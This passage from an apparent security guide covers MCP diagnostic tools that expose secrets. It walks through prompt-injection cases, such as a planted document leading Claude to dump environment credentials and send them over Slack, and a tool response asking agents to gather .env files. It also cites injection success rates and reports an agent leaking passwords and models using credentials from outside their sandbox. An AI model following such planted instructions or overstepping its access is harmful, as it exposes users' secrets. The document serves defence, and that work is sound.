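3. The search put the planted sentence in Claude's context. The sentence presented sending the two credentials over Slack as a normal feature of an MCP server.
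4. Claude requested `printEnv`, which returned the server's environment, including both credentials.
5. Claude tried to post them in a Slack channel, found that it had not joined the channel, and sent them in a direct message to the person named in the document.

The paper's main text instead describes the last step as a Slack notification to the whole company. In both versions the credentials left the user's computer, but the attacker would need to be able to read messages in that Slack workspace to get them.

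The user made the attack much easier by telling Claude in advance to perform whatever actions the search returned. Radosevich and Halloran also show a successful run without reporting how many attempts failed. Their demonstration shows that the whole attack path works, but not how often a current model would follow it after a more careful request.

No server in the demonstration was malicious. Chroma supplied the attacker's text, the "everything" server read the credentials, and the Slack server provided a way to send them out. Someone reviewing the "everything" server alone could have found `printEnv`, but couldn't have known that the user would also connect Slack. A review therefore has to cover all the servers an application uses together.

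The planted sentence concerned two credentials, but `printEnv` can't return only those two variables, so the attack also exposed others. The published configuration has entries for Amazon cloud keys in the same `env` block, so any real keys there would have entered the context as well.

Radosevich and Halloran also built a scanner that uses language models to look for weaknesses in a set of MCP servers. Its recommendations included keeping sensitive information out of environment variables, so that a tool like `printEnv` has no secrets to return, and restricting access to Slack, which would limit its use for sending data out.

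*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, lists access to `printEnv` or a similar tool as a common example of credential theft, though the scenario it gives is hypothetical. Willison, in *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, describes a similar attack demonstrated by PromptArmor, which planted instructions in an online integration guide. Gemini, running in Google's Antigravity coding application, collected credentials from the user's workspace and sent them out through a browser.

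### A tool response that asks for configuration

A tool's own response can contain the hostile instructions. For their November 2025 paper, *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Errico, Ngiam and Sojan built a remote server with two tools. One returned documentation for software libraries, as users would expect, and the other accepted feedback. When an agent submitted feedback, the server returned an acknowledgement, followed by a claim that the user's company required further details, including the contents of `.env` files, database connection settings and other configuration. The response also included instructions for the agent to collect these details with whatever tools it had and submit them as more feedback.

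The feedback tool delivered the attacker's text and also gave the attacker a way to get data out. A tool's arguments go to whoever runs the server, so the attacker didn't need Slack or email. But the server was on another machine and couldn't read the user's settings, so the attack depended on the agent having another tool that could, such as a file reader or a configuration tool. A malicious server installed on the user's own computer could often read the files without involving the model, because it would run with the user's permissions.

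Errico and colleagues report that "multiple commercial AI agents complied", but they don't name the agents or give the number of trials. They also don't say which tools the agents used to collect the information, so the demonstration can't be tied specifically to diagnostic tools or code execution. The feedback tool's description also asked for detailed logs and output from the agent's other tools, so the response may have worked partly because the description had prepared the agent for it.

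### Three deployments of the order desk

The order-desk server has the same configuration tool wherever it runs, but the risk depends on how the server is used. The table compares a customer chat, a staff-only assistant that reads customers' delivery notes, and a developer's test copy.

| Condition | Public customer chat | Staff assistant | Developer's test copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool can read the secret | Yes, all four secrets | Yes, all four secrets | No, the secrets are fake |
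| Attacker-written text reaches the context | Yes, in the customer's messages | Yes, in delivery notes | No, the developer wrote all the messages and orders |
| The model makes the call and passes on the result | Possible | Possible, though it must also send an email | Possible, because the developer may ask it to |
| An outbound channel reaches the attacker | Yes, the assistant's reply | Yes, the email tool | No, the developer gets the reply and the fake email token can't send anything |
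| Could an attacker steal a real secret? | Yes | Yes | No |

The shop should remove the configuration tool from the public chat or rewrite it to return no secret values. The chat can't work without the customer's messages and the assistant's replies, and the shop can't guarantee how the model will behave, so the tool's access to the secrets is the one condition it can dependably remove.

The staff assistant is harder to attack because the attacker can't adjust the instructions after seeing a reply. The model also has to request the configuration tool and then the email tool, and a staff member may notice. Errico and colleagues describe a similar danger in which a hypothetical support ticket asks an agent to collect and upload company logs.

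Restricting the staff assistant's emails to the address on the order would not stop the attacker, who placed the order and chose that address. A tool that sent fixed messages with no free text would be safer. Hiding delivery notes from the model would also leave a gap, because a customer can write instructions in other fields, such as the name or the street address.

The test copy is safe only while its secrets are fake and its content comes from the developer. If she starts it from her usual shell, it may inherit her real cloud credentials. If she loads last month's orders, she brings in text written by customers. Neither change requires editing the server's code, so whoever approved the original test copy should check it again before she connects it to a working email account or any other outbound channel.

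## How far a model can be relied on to refuse

A developer who wants to keep the order desk's configuration tool might argue that the model itself protects the secrets. AI companies train their models to withhold passwords and to ignore commands planted in documents, so a well-trained model should answer the question about the sender address and leave the payment key out of its reply. The banking-agent test by Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues gives this argument some support, since most models withheld passwords even when the rest of the attack succeeded.

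To refuse only attackers, the model would have to tell their requests from those of staff, but both may ask for the same thing in the same words. If it refused every call to the debugging tool, the tool would be useless. It will therefore normally make the call, and any refusal will come after the four secrets are already in its context. The refusal also has to work every time, because a single failure is enough to expose the payment key.

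### Refusals in 2025

Radosevich and Halloran, whose planted document led Claude to send credentials over Slack, also tested what happens when a user asks directly for something harmful. They asked Claude 3.7 to add a line to a file that runs whenever the user opens a terminal. The line would have let anyone who connected to the computer take control of it. When they disguised the line in a numeric code, Claude decoded it, explained the danger and refused. When they wrote it in plain text, Claude mentioned the risk but added the line anyway. Both versions would have had much the same effect, so the danger of the request doesn't explain why Claude refused only one of them.

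Meta's Llama-3.3-70B refused mainly when the wording was openly hostile. The requests it refused differed from those it completed only by a phrase containing a word such as "hack" or "steal". Without that phrase, the model completed several credential thefts with no warning. A real attacker has no reason to include such a word. Radosevich and Halloran concluded that testing a model's refusals can give a false sense of security, since a tester who sees one refusal may assume that the attack doesn't work.

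### Injection tests in 2026

Newer models are much better at refusing. Many of the published figures come from Gray Swan, a security company that tests whether agents obey hostile instructions in the content they read and also runs public competitions. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on one competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, trying to hijack the agent and keep the user from noticing. At least one attack succeeded against every model.

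*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results for Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. An attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's best result was for browsing in its own software, where attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

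In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of model safety. The company also tests models privately for AI companies, but it says it pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon the lowest injection rate, 2.3% within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a rate of 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Neither report gives an exact rate for Claude Opus 5.5 or any rate for GPT-6 Astra, or explains what safeguards were running.

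The table includes two earlier Claude models because VentureBeat reported their results by setting, both with and without Anthropic's added safeguards.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
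| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, no added safeguards | 1 | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, with safeguards | 1 | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 94.3% |

These rates depend on the attacker as well as the model. The coding test of Opus 4.8 used an adaptive attacker, which changes its approach in response to the model, and VentureBeat reports that 7.03% of single attempts succeeded. On the Gray Swan benchmark, 0.5% of single attempts against the same model succeeded.

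The gap is wider for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained on attacks from GPT-Red, an automated attacker it built. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that the trained model failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. At that rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed less than 1% of the time, compared with the 20.0% that Gray Swan's benchmark found. The two tests used different attacks, so the figures can't be compared exactly. But Gray Swan's figure is probably the better guide to a real theft, because a thief will use attacks other than GPT-Red's, and a model will usually do best against the attacker it trained with.

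Newer models aren't always more resistant to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to produce forbidden output. The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's report on two models released in November 2026. The company found that they had become less resistant and adjusted their refusals. How well a model handles harmful requests also depends on the instructions it is given. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled such requests better in its own chat application, which adds safety instructions, than when developers used the model without any. A shop that builds its own assistant has to write those instructions itself.

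Most of these tests combine many kinds of attack, so none of the rates measures how likely a model is to reveal a server's settings. A test of the order desk could find a higher or lower rate.

### Hostile values that look ordinary

Li and colleagues, who counted credential leaks across a whole registry of agent skills, also tested whether a live agent would pass hostile text into a skill. They gave gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, a tool for running shell commands. They sampled 200 skills that their analyser had flagged for possible code vulnerabilities. For each one, they hid a harmless command in content the agent had to process, such as the field for a destination city. They counted an attack as successful if the command ran and left a marker in a file.

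The command ran for 97 of the 200 skills, or 48.5%. It didn't request settings, so this rate doesn't measure how often secrets leaked, but a hostile command run in the same place could read the environment. The rate also doesn't apply to the models of late 2026.

In 95 of the 97 successful attacks, the agent copied the planted value into its own command line, and the shell ran the hidden command before the skill started. When the 97 attacks were repeated with the same model, 92 succeeded again with the original shell tool, but only 10 succeeded with a tool that passed each argument to the program as plain text. Changing a few lines of the surrounding software prevented most of the attacks that the model had not stopped.

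In a smaller pilot, the model often rewrote a city name, which happened to remove the hidden command, but it passed on web addresses and dates unchanged. An explicit instruction to leave the value alone could prevent this rewriting. The larger gpt-4o refused values that were recognisably code, even with that instruction, but accepted ones that looked like ordinary arguments. Requests for server settings have the same problem, because an attacker's request can look like routine debugging.

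### Repeated attempts

A low success rate protects a secret only if the attacker makes few attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99^100), and better than even odds after 69. Real systems have had success rates of this size. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% rate against an adaptive attacker as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". At Opus 5's 0.2% rate, even odds would take 347 attempts, which a program could make in an afternoon if the chat had no limit on messages.

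Real attempts aren't independent, though. The next table compares the formula's prediction with measured results, including those for Claude Opus 4.5 reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model and test | Success with one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
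| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The measured rate is lower every time. This is probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so an attacker who has failed 50 times is probably facing a hard one. Suppose that attacks never succeed against half of deployments and succeed 2% of the time against the other half. The average is still 1% per attempt, but the chance of success after 100 attempts is 43%, rather than the 63% it would be if every deployment had a 1% rate. The lower figure shouldn't reassure operators much, because they don't know which half their deployment is in.

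Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. In a public chat, an attacker sees each refusal and can change the next message. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports a test of 15 models that compared single messages with longer conversations. In the longer conversations, the success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 3.6% to 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, but fell from 64.9% to 30.9% for Amazon's Nova Micro. The attacks also covered content such as hate speech, so these figures don't measure leaked secrets, but they show that testing only single messages can be very misleading.

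An attacker may also practise on a simulation or copy first. Before OpenAI used GPT-Red to attack a vending machine run by an AI agent, GPT-Red rehearsed in a simulation. It then achieved all three of its goals against the real machine, including cutting the price of an item to 50 cents. Someone who wants the shop's payment key could similarly build a copy of the assistant with the same model and practise on it, so the shop's logs might show only the final attempt.

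Whoever wrote the delivery note at the order desk gets no feedback, but the attack runs again each time staff look up the order. These attempts vary less than newly written ones because the wording is the same, though the rest of the conversation differs each time.

### Disclosure without an attacker

A model that resists attacks can still leak secrets when no one is attacking it. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all the computer's environment variables instead and leaked live passwords. The article also mentions HR tokens, and entire configuration files that the assistant read repeatedly over ten sessions.

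TechRadar published the article in November 2026, but the case comes from the security vendor NordLayer and its AI Scout product, and NordLayer has a commercial interest in such a story. Part of the account is also the assistant's own admission, which is weak evidence unless logs support it. The account is still plausible, because the environment is a sensible place to look for a missing setting, and a developer might do the same. The task contained nothing hostile for the model to refuse.

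Anthropic tested related behaviour in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

A secret can also spread once an assistant has it. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports on a study of the coding assistant Claude Code by Apiiro, a security company. When a developer approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, the application saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file. Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of these files. Claude had helped commit the file in 539 of the 1,105 repositories with real secrets. GitGuardian, another security company, found that code changes made with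 AI assistance leaked secrets at about twice the human rate in 2025, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026).

At the order desk, an ordinary staff question about the sender address could likewise leave the payment key in a stored transcript that many employees can read.

### What refusal training contributes

Training makes theft harder. An early version of GPT-Red found a method that fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, but Help Net Security reports that the method works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the sample conversations that OpenAI tested involved stealing cloud credentials or forwarding API keys, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI's GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026).

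Safeguards can also make an attack more expensive. The research non-profit FAR.AI searched for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). It found one for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and about $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost for those two above $14,200. The requests concerned weapons and cyberattacks, and someone asking for a configuration printout may not trigger the same safeguards. Still, an attacker who needs more time and more attempts is easier to notice.

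Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in some coding tests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more legitimate ones. A model strict enough to protect a configuration tool might also refuse staff who need to use it.

Refusal is most useful for secrets that enter the context by accident, through an untested error message or a tool that a reviewer missed. In those cases it may be the only thing that keeps the secret out of a reply. Refusal is a poor reason to keep a tool known to return secrets, because the developer can remove them from its output.

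The developer of an MCP server often doesn't choose the model either. The shop can choose a model with a low injection rate for its own assistant and test it before each upgrade. But if the developer publishes the order-desk server for other shops to install, one may connect its configuration tool to Gemini 4 Argon, which had an injection rate of 2.3% on Gray Swan's test, and another to Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which had a rate of 94.3%.

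## Writing diagnostic tools that return no secret values

The shop's developer wanted to know which sender address the server had loaded, but her tool returned all 14 variables. A safer tool is written for a specific question and returns only the answer. Developers can diagnose most configuration faults by asking one of a few questions, and code can answer all of them without returning a secret.

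| Question | What the handler does | What the tool returns |
|---|---|---|
| Is the variable set? | Checks that the value isn't empty | `set` or `missing` |
| Is the value well formed? | Compares it with the format that the service documents | `well formed` or `badly formed` |
| Does the service accept it? | Makes one harmless request with it | `accepted`, `rejected` or `unreachable` |
| Which version is running? | Reads the release number | The release number |

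The handler still reads the secret to answer the first three questions, but only a fixed word leaves the server.

### Four designs in order of preference

The safest design is to have no diagnostic tool. This suits the shop's public chat because customers have no reason to debug the server, but it means nobody can investigate a fault from within that chat.

The next best option is to move the diagnostics to an operator's channel, which people can use but the model can't, such as a command that a developer runs after logging in to the server. This suits faults that need a full look at the settings. It is less convenient, since the developer needs her own access and the assistant can't help her interpret what she finds. An administrator's page on the internal network doesn't qualify if the assistant has a tool that can fetch pages from that network. If the developer pastes the output into the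 chat, any secrets in it enter the model's context.

If staff need the assistant's help with a fault, the tool should return only the result of a check, such as `rejected`. Such a tool will miss any fault that no one thought to check for.

The last choice is an allowlist of named harmless fields. It is right when the developer needs the value itself, as with the sender address. It ranks below a check because real values leave the server, so someone must decide in advance that each field is harmless, and that decision can go out of date. The warehouse system's address is harmless now, but if the warehouse company starts putting an access key in its addresses, the tool will return the key. An allowlist also slows debugging a little because adding a field requires a code change.

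### The order desk's tool, rewritten

The original handler was short:

```js
async function showConfig() {
  return {
    content: [{ type: "text", text: JSON.stringify(process.env, null, 2) }]
  };
}
```

This is its output, with invented values and without eight of the harmless settings:

```json
{
  "PORT": "8080",
  "MAIL_FROM": "test@shop.example",
  "DATABASE_URL": "postgres://orders:FAKE-PASSWORD@db.example/shop",
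  "PAYMENT_KEY": "FAKE-PAYMENT-KEY",
  "EMAIL_TOKEN": "FAKE-EMAIL-TOKEN",
  "SESSION_KEY": "FAKE-SESSION-KEY"
}
```

The replacement deals only with email. It combines two checks with an allowlist of two fields:

```js
async function emailStatus() {
  const token = process.env.EMAIL_TOKEN ?? "";
  const status = {
    release: process.env.RELEASE ?? "missing",
    senderAddress: process.env.MAIL_FROM ?? "missing",
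    emailToken: tokenFormat(token),
    emailService: await tryLogin(token)
  };
  return {
    content: [{ type: "text", text: JSON.stringify(status, null, 2) }]
  };
}

function tokenFormat(token) {
  if (!token) return "missing";
  return /^em_[A-Za-z0-9]{32}$/.test(token) ? "well formed" : "badly formed";
}

async function tryLogin(token) {
  if (tokenFormat(token) !== "well formed") return "not tried";
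  try {
    const reply = await fetch("https://api.mail.example/account", {
      headers: { Authorization: `Bearer ${token}` }
    });
    if (reply.ok) return "accepted";
    return reply.status === 401 ? "rejected" : "unclear";
  } catch {
    return "unreachable";
  }
}
```

The new output is:

```json
{
  "release": "2026.10.2",
  "senderAddress": "test@shop.example",
  "emailToken": "well formed",
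  "emailService": "accepted"
}
```

This answers the developer's question. The live server has loaded the test address, and the email token is fine. The handler reads each variable by name, so the tool won't return a fifteenth variable that someone adds later.

The tool takes no arguments, which protects the checks as well as the fields. If `tryLogin` accepted a web address from the model so that staff could test other services, an attacker could supply the address of their own server, and the order desk would send it the email token.

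A check that accepts a guess is also dangerous. The token has 32 random letters and digits after its prefix, which gives 62^32 possibilities, far too many to try. But if a tool reported whether the token begins with text the caller supplies, an attacker could find the characters one at a time, in at most 62 × 32 = 1,984 calls. If the caller could supply a search pattern, each call could rule out about half of the remaining candidates for a character, and about 192 calls would be enough.

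Each call to `emailStatus` also sends a request to the email company, so a hostile user could use up the shop's request limit. Storing the result for a minute prevents this. Similarly, according to Spring Boot's *Endpoints*, the monitoring pages of this widely used Java framework automatically cache responses to read operations that take no parameters.

### Published tools with limited output

Some published MCP servers already work this way. Glama's *mcp-echo-env* describes a server for checking whether a chat application passes on the right workspace settings. Its one tool returns two variables, the working directory and a short name for the workspace, and ignores any other variable names the caller supplies. Even this output reveals a little, because the directory path often includes the user's account name.

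The `get_environment` tool reports facts about the machine it runs on without reading the environment variables. Its handler, as Glama reproduces it, builds the answer from operating-system functions, so a new secret in the environment can't appear in the output. The tool does return the exact versions of Node.js and its bundled libraries, which could help an attacker find a known vulnerability, so it belongs in a staff assistant rather than a public chat.

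A third server, mcp-env-tools, works on `.env` files. According to its README, it can list variable names with the values masked, report which required variables are missing, and compare the file with a template. These functions help find forgotten or misspelled variables, which are a common fault. Another tool turns a `.env` file into a template by removing the values and keeping the comments. Developers often disable a setting by commenting out its line, so a reviewer should check whether an old password in such a line would remain in the template.

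### Fixed output schemas

An output schema is a published description of the fields a tool may return. It can catch a later mistake, such as a developer adding the payment key to the status object. Model Context Protocol's *Structured Output* explains how this works in the official Python SDK for building MCP servers. The developer declares the handler's return type, and the SDK turns that type into a schema and validates each result against it before the result leaves the server. If the result doesn't match, the call fails.

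A Python version of the order desk's tool could declare its result like this, using the Pydantic validation library:

```python
class EmailStatus(BaseModel):
    model_config = ConfigDict(extra="forbid", hide_input_in_errors=True)

    release: str
    sender_address: str
    email_token: Literal["missing", "badly formed", "well formed"]
    email_service: Literal["accepted", "rejected", "unclear",
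                           "unreachable", "not tried"]
```

In a Pydantic model, a `str` field accepts any text, including a password, while a `Literal` field accepts only the listed values. Pydantic ignores undeclared fields by default, but setting `extra="forbid"` makes them an error. A validation error normally includes the rejected data, as the SDK's example log entry shows, and here that data could include the payment key. The `hide_input_in_errors` setting leaves the data out of the error.

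Some return types give no protection. A handler that declares `dict[str, str]`, meaning any set of named text values, could return all 14 variables and pass validation. If the handler returns a class without type hints, the SDK silently drops the schema. Setting `structured_output=True` makes the server fail at start-up instead.

Few servers seem to use these schemas. *Structured Content vs Content*, a survey of 22 popular MCP servers, found that 18 returned only text, without the separate structured data that a schema describes. Choosing safe fields matters more than having a schema, because if a developer declares a `payment_key` field, the SDK will validate it and send it.

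### Errors with a reference number

`tryLogin` catches its own failures and returns a fixed word. Other handlers will fail in ways their developers didn't foresee, and the error text then comes from whichever library raised the error. Whether that text reaches the model depends on the SDK and its version.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Handling errors*, when an unexpected exception occurs in version 2 of the Python SDK, the model receives only "Error executing tool" and the tool's name, and the details go to the server's log. But Model Context Protocol's *Troubleshooting*, in an August 2026 copy that also covers version 2, has an example where the result includes an ordinary exception's message. Version 1 also passed on error text, at least for servers built on the SDK's low-level interface, and Model Context Protocol's *Migration Guide* lists this among the behaviours that version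 2 changed. Version 1 still gets security fixes, as Real Python's *Python News August 2026* (2026) notes, so some servers will probably stay on it for a while. The developer lexwhiting proposed a fix for the TypeScript SDK because it sent the client any error that a handler threw, including connection strings and internal hostnames. The proposal was still open in April 2026.

A handler that catches its own errors doesn't depend on any of this:

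```js
async function orderTool({ orderId }) {
  try {
    return await lookUpOrder(orderId);
  } catch (error) {
    const ref = crypto.randomUUID();
    operatorLog.error({ ref, error });
    return {
      isError: true,
      content: [{ type: "text", text: `Order lookup failed. Reference: ${ref}` }]
    };
  }
}
```

A staff member can give the reference to the developer, who searches the log for it and finds the full error. GraphQL's *Error masking*, a guideline for a different kind of web service, recommends the same arrangement. Under this guideline, responses never include stack traces, and the allowlist of error codes is empty by default.

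Staff can't tell one kind of fault from another by a reference number alone, so it helps to add a category from a fixed list. A library from DataRobot, an AI software company, has six categories: schema, validation, authentication, not found, upstream and internal. At the order desk, "authentication" would suggest a problem with the shop's key, and "upstream" would suggest that the other company's service is down.

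Logging the full error puts any secret it contains in the log. No tool should be able to read that log. Otherwise, an attacker could use the reference number to find the right entry. If a library is known to put keys in its error messages, as Python's `requests` does when the key is part of the URL, the handler should log only the error's type and status code.

Developers can also undo the SDK's protection by accident. The Python SDK provides the `ToolError` exception for messages that the model should see, such as "no order with that number". If a developer catches a database error and puts its text in a `ToolError`, the text goes to the model. The error branch of the `get_environment` tool also returns the raw error message. This probably does little harm there because the handler only calls operating-system functions, but someone could copy the pattern to a handler that connects to a database.

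### Secret types that don't print themselves

A secret type is a small wrapper around a secret that gives a placeholder when code prints it or converts it to text. In JavaScript it can be this short:

```js
class Secret {
  #value;
  constructor(value) { this.#value = value; }
  reveal() { return this.#value; }
  toString() { return "[secret]"; }
  toJSON() { return "[secret]"; }
}
```

The `#` makes the value private to the class. The order desk's payment check copied the payment key into a settings object, then logged and returned that object. If the first line had been `const key = new Secret(process.env.PAYMENT_KEY)`, the tool would have returned `"auth":"[secret]"`, and the key would not have appeared in the log entry either. In Python, Pydantic provides an equivalent called `SecretStr`.

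The wrapper also makes code review easier. Code can get the real value only by calling `reveal()`, so searching for that name finds every place where the secret leaves the wrapper. The payment request needs one such call, and any other call is worth questioning.

Once code calls `reveal()`, the result is ordinary text, and an HTTP library may include it in an error message. The original also remains in `process.env`, so a `printEnv` tool would still return it. Secret types prevent accidental exposure of values that the program has wrapped, but they don't remove secrets from the process.

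### What masks and hashes reveal

Developers who want to keep some detail often return a masked preview, such as the last four characters of a key. How much this reveals depends on the secret's length and randomness.

| Secret | Possible values | Left to guess after a four-character preview |
|---|---|---|
| Four-digit code | 10,000 | 1 |
| Random 8-character password of letters and digits | About 218 trillion | About 14.8 million |
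| Random 32-character key of letters and digits | About 2 × 10^57 | About 1.5 × 10^50 |

The preview barely weakens the long key, but it removes most of the password's protection. A login page that limits attempts might still stop an attacker from making 14.8 million guesses, but a computer can test that many against a stolen password hash in moments. Passwords that people choose are even easier to guess, because a few characters may suggest the whole word.

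A mask that prints one asterisk per character also reveals the secret's length. If two tools show different parts of the same secret, someone who can call both tools can see both parts. A general-purpose masking function is risky because it treats a short password the same way as a long key.

Some tools instead return a hash, a fixed-length fingerprint computed from the secret. Nobody can reverse a good hash function, but an attacker can hash guesses and compare the results. For a four-digit code, that takes at most 10,000 guesses, which a laptop can make in a fraction of a second. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and trying them all at a trillion guesses per second would take about 10^19 years.

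The same function therefore protects one secret but not the other. Adding a random value, known as a salt, before hashing doesn't protect the four-digit code if the attacker can see the salt, because they can add it to each guess. Hashing a whole connection string doesn't help much either, because an attacker may already know the username, hostname and database name, which leaves only the password to guess.

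Developers usually show a preview or hash of a key to find out whether the server has loaded the old key or the new one. A version label can show this without revealing any part of the key. The developer could store a setting such as `PAYMENT_KEY_VERSION=2026-09` beside the key and update both together. The label can be wrong if someone changes only the key, so it is still useful to check that the payment company accepts the key.

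### Lookups by name and filters by name

A tool that looks up any variable by name lets the model calling it request a secret. With version 2 of the Python SDK, the server can choose the variable instead. Model Context Protocol's *What's new* explains that the server's own code can fill in a parameter without the model seeing it. The tool's result would still go into the model's context, so the code should choose only among harmless fields.

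Many developers try to make diagnostic tools safe by masking variables whose names suggest they hold secrets. Early versions of Spring Boot took this approach in `/env`, a page in its Actuator monitoring module that shows the application's settings. By default, the page masked only values whose names matched certain patterns, such as names ending in "password" or "secret", according to Spring Boot's *Actuator*.

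A GitHub issue describes how a password could get past this filter. One setting held a database address with a placeholder for the password, and another held the password. The page masked the password setting. But when someone requested the address setting by name, the server filled in the real password and returned the complete address, because nothing in that setting's name marked it as secret.

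Version 3.0, released in 2022, dropped the patterns and masked every value by default, a change described in Spring Boot's migration guide as "a more secure default". Operators can choose to show the values always or only to authorised users. Under the second option, any logged-in user counts as authorised unless the operator names specific roles. If the shop's chat application logged in to fetch `/env` for the model, it would receive every value unmasked. The default of never showing values is the right setting for a page that a model can reach.

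Steeltoe, a set of libraries with similar monitoring pages for .NET applications, kept filtering by name and had the same kind of leak four years later. OSV's *Steeltoe's env sanitizer misses connection strings* (2026) records that Steeltoe's filter looked for names ending in words such as `password`, `secret`, `key` and `token`. The usual .NET name for a database connection string contains none of these words, so the page returned the whole string, including the password. The maintainers fixed this in versions 4.2.0 and 3.4.0.

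At the order desk, the same list would mask `PAYMENT_KEY`, `EMAIL_TOKEN` and `SESSION_KEY` but not `DATABASE_URL`. A developer could add "url" to the list, but would still have to predict the name of every future secret. If the developer forgets to add a name to an allowlist, the tool only hides a harmless setting.

### Leaving debug tools out of production builds

During development, a tool that prints everything can be reasonable if all the secrets are fake. Many teams put such a tool behind a switch, such as a `DEBUG_TOOLS` variable that is off in production. This leaves the dangerous code on the live server, where changing one setting enables it. Someone may turn the switch on during an outage and forget to turn it off, or copy a test configuration to the live server.

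If the switch only removes the tool from the `tools/list` response, the handler may still run when a client requests the tool by name. Spring Boot makes a related distinction between no longer offering a monitoring page over the web and denying all access to it. When an operator denies all access, the framework removes the page's code from the running application.

Leaving the tool out of the production build is safer because no setting can then turn it on. The order desk could keep its debug tools in `debug-tools.js`, import that file only in the development version of the server, and exclude it from the package that goes to the live server. The developer then can't switch the tool on to investigate a live fault, so she needs an operator's channel in place before one happens.

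### When a developer needs the actual value

Some developers will object that checks aren't enough. A payment key can be set, well formed and accepted, and still be wrong because it belongs to another account. A full printout can also reveal faults nobody thought to check for, such as a misspelled variable name.

To catch a key from the wrong account, the tool could report the account's name, which many services will return for a given key. It could also report whether a key is for testing or for live payments. To find a misspelled variable name, the developer needs only a list of variable names, which they can get through the operator's channel.

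Checks written in advance will miss some unexpected faults, and a developer will then have to log in to the server or the hosting platform and look at the values herself. That may take her ten minutes. But she already has permission to see those values, and she can read them there without sending them to the company that hosts the model or leaving them in a stored conversation. The assistant can still help with the diagnosis if she describes the fault, for example that a key has a stray quotation mark at the end, without pasting in the key. If the same fault comes up again, she can add a check for it to the tool.

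## Keeping secrets out of the processes that tools can read

The order desk's new `emailStatus` tool returns four harmless fields, but the process that runs it still has all 14 variables in its environment, including the four secrets. Any other code in that process can read them. A developer may add a shell tool, an error-reporting library may attach the environment to its reports, or an attacker may get malicious code into a dependency update. Rewriting one tool doesn't prevent any of this, so the shop also needs to take the secrets out of the process.

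The table shows what an environment dump in a tool's process would reveal if the shop made a series of changes, each added to the previous ones. A vault is a service that stores secrets and gives them to programs that prove their identity. A credential broker is a separate service that adds a secret to an outgoing request, so the program making the request never holds it.

| Arrangement | Secrets in a dump | What hostile code in the process can still do |
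|---|---|---|
| One process with every setting | 4 | Use all four |
| Allowlisted environment | 3 | Use all three, and perhaps read the launcher's environment |
| One process for each service | 1 in each process | Use that one |
| Vault, with a login token in the environment | 1, the login token | Fetch the secret for that process |
| Vault, with an identity from the hosting platform | 0 | Fetch the secret for that process |
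| Short-lived tokens where services offer them | 0 | Use a token until it expires, or request another |
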